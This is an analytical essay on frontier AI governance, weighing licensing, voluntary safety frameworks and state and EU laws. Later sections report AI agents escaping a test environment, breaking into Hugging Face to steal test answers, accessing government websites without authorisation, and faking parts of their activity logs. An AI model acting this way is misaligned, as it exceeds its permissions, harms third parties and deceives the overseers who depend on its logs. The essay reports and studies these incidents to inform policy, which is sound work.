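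Preventing the agency from using its own judgement makes it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike, but it also means the agency can't block a model that the developer and a qualified evaluator both wrongly conclude is safe. The choice of evaluator is therefore very important. Anthropic recognises that companies might look for a lenient one, and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. That would be a strong protection, but the framework presents it only as a possibility.

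### Support from outside the companies

Some people outside the AI developers want a stricter system than Anthropic's. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that a model that fails its review should stay off the market. CAISI or government-licensed private auditors could review the models. Sexton would give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first, and would make decisions temporary and reversible where possible.

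The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that Sexton criticizes, would create outside checks that stop short of licensing. A private auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model. But nobody would have to decide before release whether the model was safe enough.

In September 2026, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, asked the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards. They also called for compulsory independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them, internally as well as publicly. A deployment licence alone wouldn't provide that examination. An article in Just Security suggests that governments could license training runs above a compute threshold. This would cover the period before deployment, but it would also put officials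 in charge of research whose results nobody yet knows.

Political support has grown for letting the government block unsafe AI models. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described Anthropic's ideas as far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Three months later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted the government to have that power. Their draft would also override state AI laws, a step that ARI's letter opposed.

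### Would regulators know enough?

Critics of licensing follow the economist Friedrich Hayek in arguing that officials lack the information to make complicated economic decisions well. They also worry about innovation, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a camp that would regulate the uses of AI so that developers can experiment without burdensome licences and technical standards. It adds that rules on uses can be just as onerous, and often more so.

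The critics have a good argument in CAISI's $15 million budget, which Sexton thinks is too little to assess models systematically. Sexton wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year. More money could pay for staff and computing power, but it wouldn't give the office the experience a developer gains from building the model.

Licensing gives developers a reason to share what they know about a model, because they have to explain it well enough to get approval. But this only works if officials can recognise a bad explanation, and harmless models would have to wait while officials reviewed them.

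Governments also know things that developers don't. Shavell extends the 1983 model to a case where only the regulator knows something that affects how much harm every company could do. The regulator can then use a rule to correct companies that underestimate the danger. For frontier AI, intelligence agencies may know which terrorist groups are looking for a biological weapon and what they still lack. Sexton would have evaluators consult those agencies. Private auditors would find it harder to do so.

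Rules might even help innovation. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue that unpredictable lawsuits discourage companies from trying new things, and that safety standards set in advance can reduce this risk. But this benefit depends on whether compliance gives a company some protection in court. Anthropic's framework rules out immunity for compliant developers, so they would face both regulation and lawsuits.

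### Would a licence protect the largest developers?

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. A licence can keep new competitors out. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs enough, because the rivals then have to charge more or sell less.

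If each developer had to spend $50 million a year on evaluations, that would be 10% of revenue for a company earning $500 million but 0.1% for one earning $50 billion. Anthropic's thresholds would exempt the smallest companies, and The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that they would cover only a small number of developers. Of those covered, companies just above the thresholds would have the most reason to object, because evaluations would take the largest share of their revenue.

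Anthropic could gain from licensing in other ways. It already publishes a safety framework, system cards and risk reports, so it would have less new work than some rivals. It also keeps its model weights private. An evaluator who considered safeguards would probably be stricter with a company that publishes its weights, because users can remove the safeguards. The stricter treatment would have a good safety reason, but it would still help Anthropic compete.

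Other evidence makes pure self-interest a less convincing explanation for Anthropic's position. The framework would cover Anthropic's own models, with penalties that rise with global revenue. Anthropic also wants to keep state laws unless Congress passes something at least as strict as its framework. War on the Rocks reported that two days after the essay, the US government required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its newest models. Anthropic had therefore proposed a power that the government might well use against it. But a law with the protections Anthropic suggested could also make such treatment less likely, which gives the company another reason to want one.

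A cautious developer might also support licensing because a rule that binds everyone would protect it from less cautious rivals. This motive is hard to distinguish from a wish to burden competitors. One test is whether the developer accepts requirements that would be uncomfortable for it, such as a randomly assigned evaluator.

Leland found that an industry setting its own quality standard will probably set it too high, since a high standard keeps competitors out. Frontier developers could instead prefer lenient tests of catastrophic risk, because strict ones might block their own best models. They could still benefit from a standard with expensive paperwork and easy tests, which would burden smaller rivals without making anyone much safer.

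### When a test becomes a ceiling

A developer that needs to pass a particular test has a reason to prepare for that test and to stop improving once it passes. The regulator's minimum can then become the most that anyone does. Letting victims sue is a partial answer. In Shavell's model, when companies must meet a standard and can also be sued, many of the more dangerous ones take more care than the standard requires.

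This doesn't work if lawsuits are too weak. In the last row of the earlier example, the threat of lawsuits leads developer B to spend $157 million. The rule already requires $710 million, so lawsuits give B no reason to spend more. Liability may still push developers beyond the minimum for moderate harms they could pay for, but it can't be relied on for catastrophes, where the case for licensing is strongest.

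Regulators would therefore have to keep raising the standard themselves. When Anthropic endorsed California's disclosure law, it argued that regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changed. Under its 2026 framework, an agency would review at least once a year which developers are covered. A yearly review may be too slow if AI begins to speed up AI research. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) warns that this acceleration could outpace any fixed schedule for reviewing standards. It proposes that developers report to the government on research automation every quarter, and report material changes within four business days.

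Evaluators could also use their judgement instead of a fixed pass mark. They could look for new dangers and refuse a model for reasons the rules' writers hadn't foreseen. But developers couldn't know in advance what they had to do to pass, and a biased evaluator could present its bias as judgement.

A licensing law could combine the two approaches by publishing minimum requirements for every model and letting evaluators recommend refusal on other grounds if they give evidence that the developer can challenge. Developers would know the minimum requirements, but meeting them wouldn't guarantee a license.

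## Does a strict safety practice pay the developer that adopts it?

Plug and internet standards largely enforce themselves, because a product that doesn't follow them won't connect. But if a developer skips a biology test, its model works just as well for customers and comes out sooner.

The three positions first disagree about when a strict safety practice benefits the developer that adopts it. Market adoption can largely establish strict practices if they benefit the developers that adopt them. A standards body can be enough if the benefit comes once most rivals have adopted them too. If adopters don't benefit even then, someone has to penalise the developers that refuse, and licensing is one way to do it.

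### When adoption is worth the cost

A simple condition separates these cases. A self-interested developer adopts a practice if:

v(m) + q × L ≥ c

Here m is the number of rivals that have adopted the practice, and v(m) is what the developer gains for itself by joining them. The cost of adopting, c, includes sales lost to delay. If the developer doesn't adopt the practice, outsiders find out with probability q, and the developer then loses L in fines, customers or reputation.

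The numbers below are invented. Five similar developers can adopt a common format for test results and a strict test before release, each of which costs 10. The format becomes much more useful as others adopt it, while the strict test becomes only slightly more useful. The table gives the penalty, L, that would make a developer adopt each practice if q is 0.3.

| Rivals that have adopted | Benefit of common format | Penalty needed | Benefit of strict test | Penalty needed |
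|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| 1 | 6 | 13.3 | 4.75 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 6.7 | 5.5 | 15 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 6.25 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 10 |

Without any penalty, the common format has two stable outcomes: no developer uses it, or all of them do. The first adopter would pay 10 for a benefit of 4. Once everybody uses the format, each developer gets a benefit of 12 for the same 10 and has no reason to leave. Coordination is enough to move developers from the first outcome to the second. If three agree to start, the fourth breaks even by joining and the fifth gains.

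Without a penalty, developers abandon the strict test. Even when all four rivals run it, the test costs a developer 10 and brings a benefit of 7, so the developer does better by dropping out. The next developer then has even less reason to stay. A penalty of 10 is just enough to keep a developer running the test when all four rivals do, because 7 + 0.3 × 10 = 10. If no one is running it yet, getting the first developer to adopt it takes a penalty of 20.

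Penalties between 10 and 20 make adopting the strict test a coordination problem. With a penalty of 15, no developer would adopt it first, but a developer would join once two rivals had. A standards body could then get them started. After everyone had joined, a government could reduce the penalty but, unlike with the common format, could never abolish it.

Detection matters as much as the size of the penalty. If q fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the strict test would need a penalty of 60 to get started and 30 to survive. The real value of q may well be low, since Zhu found that companies' own accounts of their revisions omit most of the significant changes. Vague promises also lower q, because nobody can catch a company breaking a promise to consider something. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the twelve companies it studied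 used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development.

The condition doesn't include harm to strangers, so a purely self-interested developer would treat a test that prevents a pandemic like one that prevents a minor nuisance if both had the same effect on its business. Many people who run AI companies do care about strangers, which in effect raises v. But their concern helps little when a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, because waiting then protects hardly anyone and costs the careful developer just as much.

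### Which practices gain from common use

A common test format clearly benefits a developer that adopts it, because the developer can run one set of tests and send the results to several customers and governments. The format becomes more valuable as more of them accept it.

Incident reports also become more useful when every developer files them, because each learns from the others' accidents. But unless the scheme restricts the reports to developers that file their own, a developer can read its rivals' reports without filing any, so shared learning gives it no reason to file.

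Some practices benefit a developer whatever its rivals do. Security for model weights protects the company's most valuable property. Monitoring can also protect the company from its own models, even when it is expensive. OpenAI introduced a monitoring system after its models broke out of a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the system's overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors.

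For long delays and withheld releases, v could instead fall as more rivals adopt, because a developer gains most from releasing early when its rivals are waiting. If v(4) were 3 instead of 7, it would take a penalty of about 23 to keep the last developer from dropping the practice, more than it took to get the first one to adopt it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could match it at a similar or lower cost. But Anthropic won't necessarily delay a model to do so. Low-cost improvements can therefore spread between companies under this clause, while a practice that requires delay may not.

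### Promises that depend on rivals

If strict practices enforced themselves, a company wouldn't need permission to weaken its safeguards when a rival had weaker ones. OpenAI gave itself that permission in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its requirements on three conditions:

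- The change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.

These conditions do limit OpenAI, and the public acknowledgement would make the change easy to detect. But the last condition ties OpenAI's minimum to the careless rival's safeguards. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 100, a rival at 40 would let OpenAI drop from 80 to 41. The first condition might not prevent this, because another weakly protected model adds little risk when criminals can already use one. A third developer could then reason the same way. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could let the whole industry weaken its standards over time.

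Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. In the new version, Anthropic separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone.

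Anthropic describes a "collective action problem" in which, if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that he didn't think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported.

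The policy now promises delay in two situations, both limited to models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |

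In the first situation, a developer loses little by delaying because no rival is close enough to take its customers. In the second, every rival has already adopted the practice. Neither promise covers the ordinary race, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that case too, but it doesn't promise to.

If every leading developer made the second promise, and each could see what the others were doing, they could all hold to a high standard without a penalty. But they could also all wait for someone else to go first, like the users in Farrell and Saloner's model. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. An outside auditor with no power to punish could still help by giving each company good evidence about the others.

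People dispute whether Anthropic broke a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the change within the company, points out that earlier versions of the policy warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had made a binding promise to pause even if other developers didn't. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now trust no developer's promises.

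The critics have a point about timing. Anthropic weakened its promise because it feared that careless rivals would go ahead while it paused, though it wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen". Expectations about what rivals will do can lead developers to abandon a safety practice as well as to adopt one.

Anthropic may still be right that a pause could leave the public worse off if it merely lets a more careless company take the lead. But every developer can make this argument about the others, and if they all act on it, nobody pauses. Anthropic itself concludes that third parties should probably decide whether safety arguments are good enough, for all the relevant companies at once.

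### What the revisions kept and what they loosened

Some revisions strengthened parts of a framework. When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, it began to track AI self-improvement as a separate risk with its own thresholds, though it also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a category that it only researches.

Google DeepMind revised its framework in February and September 2025 and again in April 2026. The latest version added a new kind of capability level in some areas and a stricter security standard. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, the latest version is an improvement overall but still relies on the company's own judgement and has little external accountability.

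Anthropic has also strengthened its oversight since the February rewrite. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July, however, it weakened its promise to show the complete reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, because some of the information is very sensitive.

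The companies have mostly added measures that don't delay releases, such as new capability levels, better security and more review, but they have loosened promises to stop, as the Future of Life Institute's index found. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* goes further, saying that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. ARI campaigns for binding rules, so it has a reason to put this strongly. But the pattern is what the condition predicts, because keeping a promise to stop puts a developer at the greatest disadvantage when rivals don't do the same.

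### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

OpenAI's conduct in August and September 2026 is the best evidence on the other side. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had Critical cyber capabilities. On 18 August it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company said the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

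OpenAI did this even though its main rival, Anthropic, had said four days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). OpenAI therefore judged a costly practice worthwhile without Anthropic's participation.

The pause was short, though. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 16 days after the announcement, and described it as its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company had strengthened its protections and at first let only trusted testers use the model's strongest cyber abilities.

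Later in September, OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models after its agents accessed government websites without authorisation. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

On 28 September OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence at completing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. This was a bigger step than a pause in training, because the company gave up a product it could have sold. It released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 days later.

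OpenAI had several self-interested reasons to be careful. An agent that breaks into other people's computers can damage the developer's own systems and expose it to lawsuits. Business customers may also not want a model that exceeds its instructions. The faults that led OpenAI to stop could hurt the company and its customers directly, so they resembled a bad plug more than a weak biology test would.

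The risk of losing staff gave it another reason. Several senior safety employees had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the August pause. Losing people who are hard to replace penalizes a developer without any action by a regulator, and staff can detect bad practice much more easily than outsiders can.

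Delay may also have cost OpenAI unusually little, because a company that can't serve all its customers loses less revenue by postponing its next product. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that by 11 September OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because Astra was using so much computing power.

OpenAI's Sam Altman also told staff that month about possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that structured safety documents "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier training run of this kind. A developer already paying for such safeguards has good reason to want its rivals to pay for them too.

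A developer that withholds a model from the public gives up sales but can still use the model to build the next one. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased system called Model 2, which performed noticeably better than its predecessor on many internal tasks. The company used it heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions that it never meant to release.

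### What employees fear

By November, people inside both companies worried that this kind of restraint wouldn't last. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control.

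Some of the sources thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Researchers and employees who knew the possible consequences of releasing these models told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. It also pointed out that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

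The sources were anonymous, and the article doesn't give the share of employees who agreed with them. But they could see models that no outsider had tested. They worry that holding back will become too expensive just as the models become most dangerous, because the strongest model is also the most valuable one to sell.

A researcher who resigned from Anthropic gave a similar account in September, telling Fortune (2026) that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The researcher also said that more senior employees were more worried.

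The evidence from 2026 therefore supports self-enforcement only up to a point. OpenAI accepted delays of a few weeks for faults that threatened the company itself. No developer in these cases held back its best model for many months while a rival sold a similar one.

### How much the threat of regulation explains

Developers may also hold back because they expect governments to act if they don't. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. After the government intervened at both companies in June, OpenAI could expect a bad accident to bring a worse penalty than any set by statute.

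Existing legal duties explain less. ARI notes that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. OpenAI has a separate framework for its California and EU duties. That framework's risk processes mainly cover models already in use outside the company, and cover internal models only in some cases. The August pause affected models still in training, so it seems to have gone further than those processes.

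It is also hard to explain by the threat of regulation alone why OpenAI announced a pause in August and Anthropic did not. Both companies faced the same US government and the same voluntary federal review. If anything, Anthropic had more reason to fear officials, who had already cut off public access to one of its models.

An accident explains the timing better than the threat of regulation does. OpenAI's models had escaped from their test environment, whereas Anthropic had accidentally connected its models to the internet, where they gained unauthorised access to other systems. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face incident had started a wider change in how the companies thought about building larger models safely. The threat of regulation may still have contributed by making the accident more damaging to OpenAI.

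The threat of new rules for everyone is weaker as an incentive because the developer that causes an accident would bear only part of the cost. Suppose an accident at one of five developers would lead to rules that cost each of them $20 million. The developer that caused it would lose $20 million, and its rivals would lose $80 million in total. It has no selfish reason to consider their losses when deciding how careful to be. Its rivals do have a reason to press it to be more careful, which may be part of why some developers want a common standards body. But if they can't see what it is doing, they may learn about the problem only after the accident.

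## How developers' practices entered the law, and what the law binds

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make large AI developers write and follow a safety framework. The leading developers were already doing most of what these laws require.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet those duties. A company can refuse to sign the Code, but it still has to obey the Act.

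| | EU Act and Code | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a framework | Developers of models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 training operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue over $500 million | Closely follows California | Closely follows California |
| What they publish | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce risk; the regulator gets the full documents | The framework, and a report with each new model | Closely follows California | Closely follows California |
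| Testing | At least state of the art | Whatever the company's framework describes | Closely follows California | Closely follows California |
| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Required for the same incidents as in California |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | None required | None required | Yearly audit from 2028 |
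| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

The New York cap comes from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The Illinois penalties and dates come from Latham & Watkins (2026), another law firm.

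### What California copied and what it added

The main duty in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came from industry practice. In the bill's opening findings, the legislature noted that major developers had "voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks". It said it was making the practice compulsory because not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

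In December 2025, three months after the governor signed the bill, METR checked twelve companies' frameworks for nine elements. The law includes some of these elements and omits others.

| Element | Frameworks that include it | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | A description |
| Oversight of whether the company follows its framework | 12 | A description |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | A description and a yearly review |
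| Security for model weights | 11 | A description |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | A description of the company's own thresholds |
| Set times for testing | 9 | No schedule, but a summary of results by release |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Only a description of how the company reviews risks before deciding |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Nothing |
| Efforts to bring out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 | Nothing |

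The law includes the elements that nearly every company had adopted, but omits the less common ones that could stop a company from releasing a model or make a test harder to pass.

Lawmakers also added duties that didn't come from the frameworks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and normally send it a quarterly summary of any assessment of the risks from using models internally. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law protects safety staff who report a danger, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to do so. These duties help the state find out what a company is doing, but they don't make the company's tests stricter.

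An earlier version of the bill was stricter. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists the changes lawmakers made to satisfy opponents. They dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. They also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, a change that became important within a year.

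New York and Illinois then copied much of California's text. New York's legislature had passed its own bill in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul thought it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Hochul signed it in December after agreeing on amendments with lawmakers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the amendments replaced much of the bill with language similar to California's. But New York gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules.

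In July 2026 Illinois became the third state to use the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result "essentially a national framework", even without federal action. This looks like tipping among legislatures rather than companies.

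### How Europe wrote its Code

The AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code. If no adequate code was ready by August, the European Commission could write common rules itself. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to lead four working groups, and about a thousand people from companies, universities, civil society and governments took part. The experts wrote three drafts, took comments on each, and published the final version on 10 July. Developers also met with the experts in separate workshops.

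In Farrell and Saloner's model of a committee, any firm can hold out until another gives way. Companies couldn't hold out here, because the experts wrote the text and the Commission could act without an agreement. The process was closer to Farrell and Simcoe's remedy for deadlock, in which a neutral party lets firms argue for a while and then decides. The process missed its deadline by ten weeks but took a little over nine months from the first full meeting, much less time than the average standard takes at the Internet Engineering Task Force.

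The Code's safety chapter is organized like a company framework, with risk tiers, evaluations, safeguards and security, but the experts added requirements that some developers had avoided. Signatories must try to bring out a model's full abilities in tests, the element that METR found least often. They must use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified evaluators. They must also assess the risk of harmful manipulation. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk three months before the Code appeared, but still signed it. So a committee can restore a practice that a developer has dropped, at least when a government is waiting to act.

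Until formal European standards exist, a company that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission said signatories would have less paperwork and more legal certainty, and it can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign has to prove compliance some other way and can expect more requests for information.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Mistral signed, yet METR's index listed the company as having published no framework. The two may be compatible because the Code requires signatories to send their frameworks to the AI Office but to publish only summaries, and only where publication helps assess or reduce risk.

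### Who sets the strictness

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how the company approaches ten topics, including the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer". Developers must explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The bill doesn't prescribe particular standards, according to the Assembly committee's analysis.

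The statute defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps with a weapon, acts without human oversight, or escapes control. But the law doesn't limit how likely such an incident may be, so the company decides how much risk is acceptable.

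The company can also change its framework, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons. It could therefore weaken a safeguard, release a model, and explain the change to the public afterwards. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its requirements when a rival releases a dangerous model. Doing so would also comply with SB 53, because OpenAI would still be following its framework.

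The law has several exceptions. A company can redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, though it must keep the full text for five years and, where possible, describe what it removed. A false statement isn't a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information available elsewhere in a substantially similar form. This exception makes sense for the contents of a chemistry textbook, but a developer could try to apply it to a model that collects scattered facts into a usable plan.

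Companies still decide how strict their safety standards are under Illinois's audit requirement. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the requirement a significant step beyond the other states' laws. It is useful because an auditor can catch a company that skips a promised test. But *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the audits check whether companies comply with their own standards, so a company that promises an easy test and runs it should pass.

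Europe gives developers less freedom. A signatory decides in advance how much risk it will accept, but it has to justify that limit to the AI Office and may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risk to be within the limit. The Commission can also fine a company whose measures don't meet the Act, and has powers to restrict its models.

The American approach has serious defenders. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policies without locking in bad ones. Under this approach, companies design their own risk management, and government bodies check what they say about it. This is a good reason to begin with disclosure, but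 it depends on those checks, and California dropped the audits that would have provided much of them.

### Whether the law rewards vague promises

A company breaks SB 53 if it fails to comply with its own framework. It can therefore reduce its legal risk by using the kind of vague wording that most frameworks already contain, such as a promise only to consider pausing.

The strength of this incentive depends on the size of the fine. A company just large enough for SB 53 to cover earns about $1.4 million a day, more than the maximum fine for one violation. Suppose a developer has promised an outside review and could make $20 million by skipping it. With a 30% chance of a $1 million fine, the expected cost of skipping the review is $300,000. A fine that small does little to discourage the company from breaking the promise, or from making it in the first place.

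At the EU's maximum, a company with $50 billion in revenue could face a fine of $1.5 billion. With the same 30% chance, the expected cost would be $450 million, which is a strong reason to keep the promise or never to make it. Larger fines therefore need to come with minimum requirements, so that a company can't escape them by being vague. The Code has some, such as state-of-the-art testing. SB 53 has a list of topics, and Singer and colleagues say California still has to choose how detailed frameworks should be.

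A similar problem affects risk assessments. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if a company must report only when it has done an assessment, and the law sets no minimum for assessments, the company has a reason to do fewer or less rigorous ones. California's duty to send summaries of internal-use risk assessments has some of this weakness, because it covers "any assessment" the company makes. A developer's framework must describe how it assesses those risks, so it can't ignore them entirely, but it could choose a shallow method.

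Companies can also divide their promises between the framework the law requires and a voluntary policy, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The law might then not cover the voluntary promises. But SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and a court could decide that the voluntary policy also counts as a framework.

#### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

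The dispute over the first alleged breach of SB 53 was about unclear wording. In early February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the rating should have triggered special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

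OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. It judged that the model lacked such autonomy, but said it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on proxy tests. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode had read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

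Whoever was right, the ambiguity helped OpenAI, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a rule when the company wrote the rule, interprets it, and chooses the test for whether it applies. The head of the Midas Project called the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. The Attorney General's office wouldn't say whether it was investigating.

### California's first year

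The law's incident-reporting duty faced its first big test in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. State officials concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report the hack. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site.

Arnold and Llerena explain why. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls. It has further conditions, and each was open to argument:

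- **Deception.** The models got past OpenAI's restrictions to steal the answers to a test, but it was unclear in July whether they had tried to hide this.
- **Outside a test designed to produce the behaviour.** The models were taking a hacking test, but OpenAI hadn't designed it to see whether they would attack a real company.
- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** This was the hardest to show, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

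Mission Local reports that a later outside investigation found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That makes the first condition easier to meet, but it also shows the problem with the law, because the state would have needed the results of an investigation to know whether the company had to report anything. Even when an incident is reportable, the report need only include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use.

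California defined critical safety incidents before anyone had seen one. New York and Illinois later copied the definition for consistency, including its gap. This fits well with Farrell and Klemperer's idea of excess early power.

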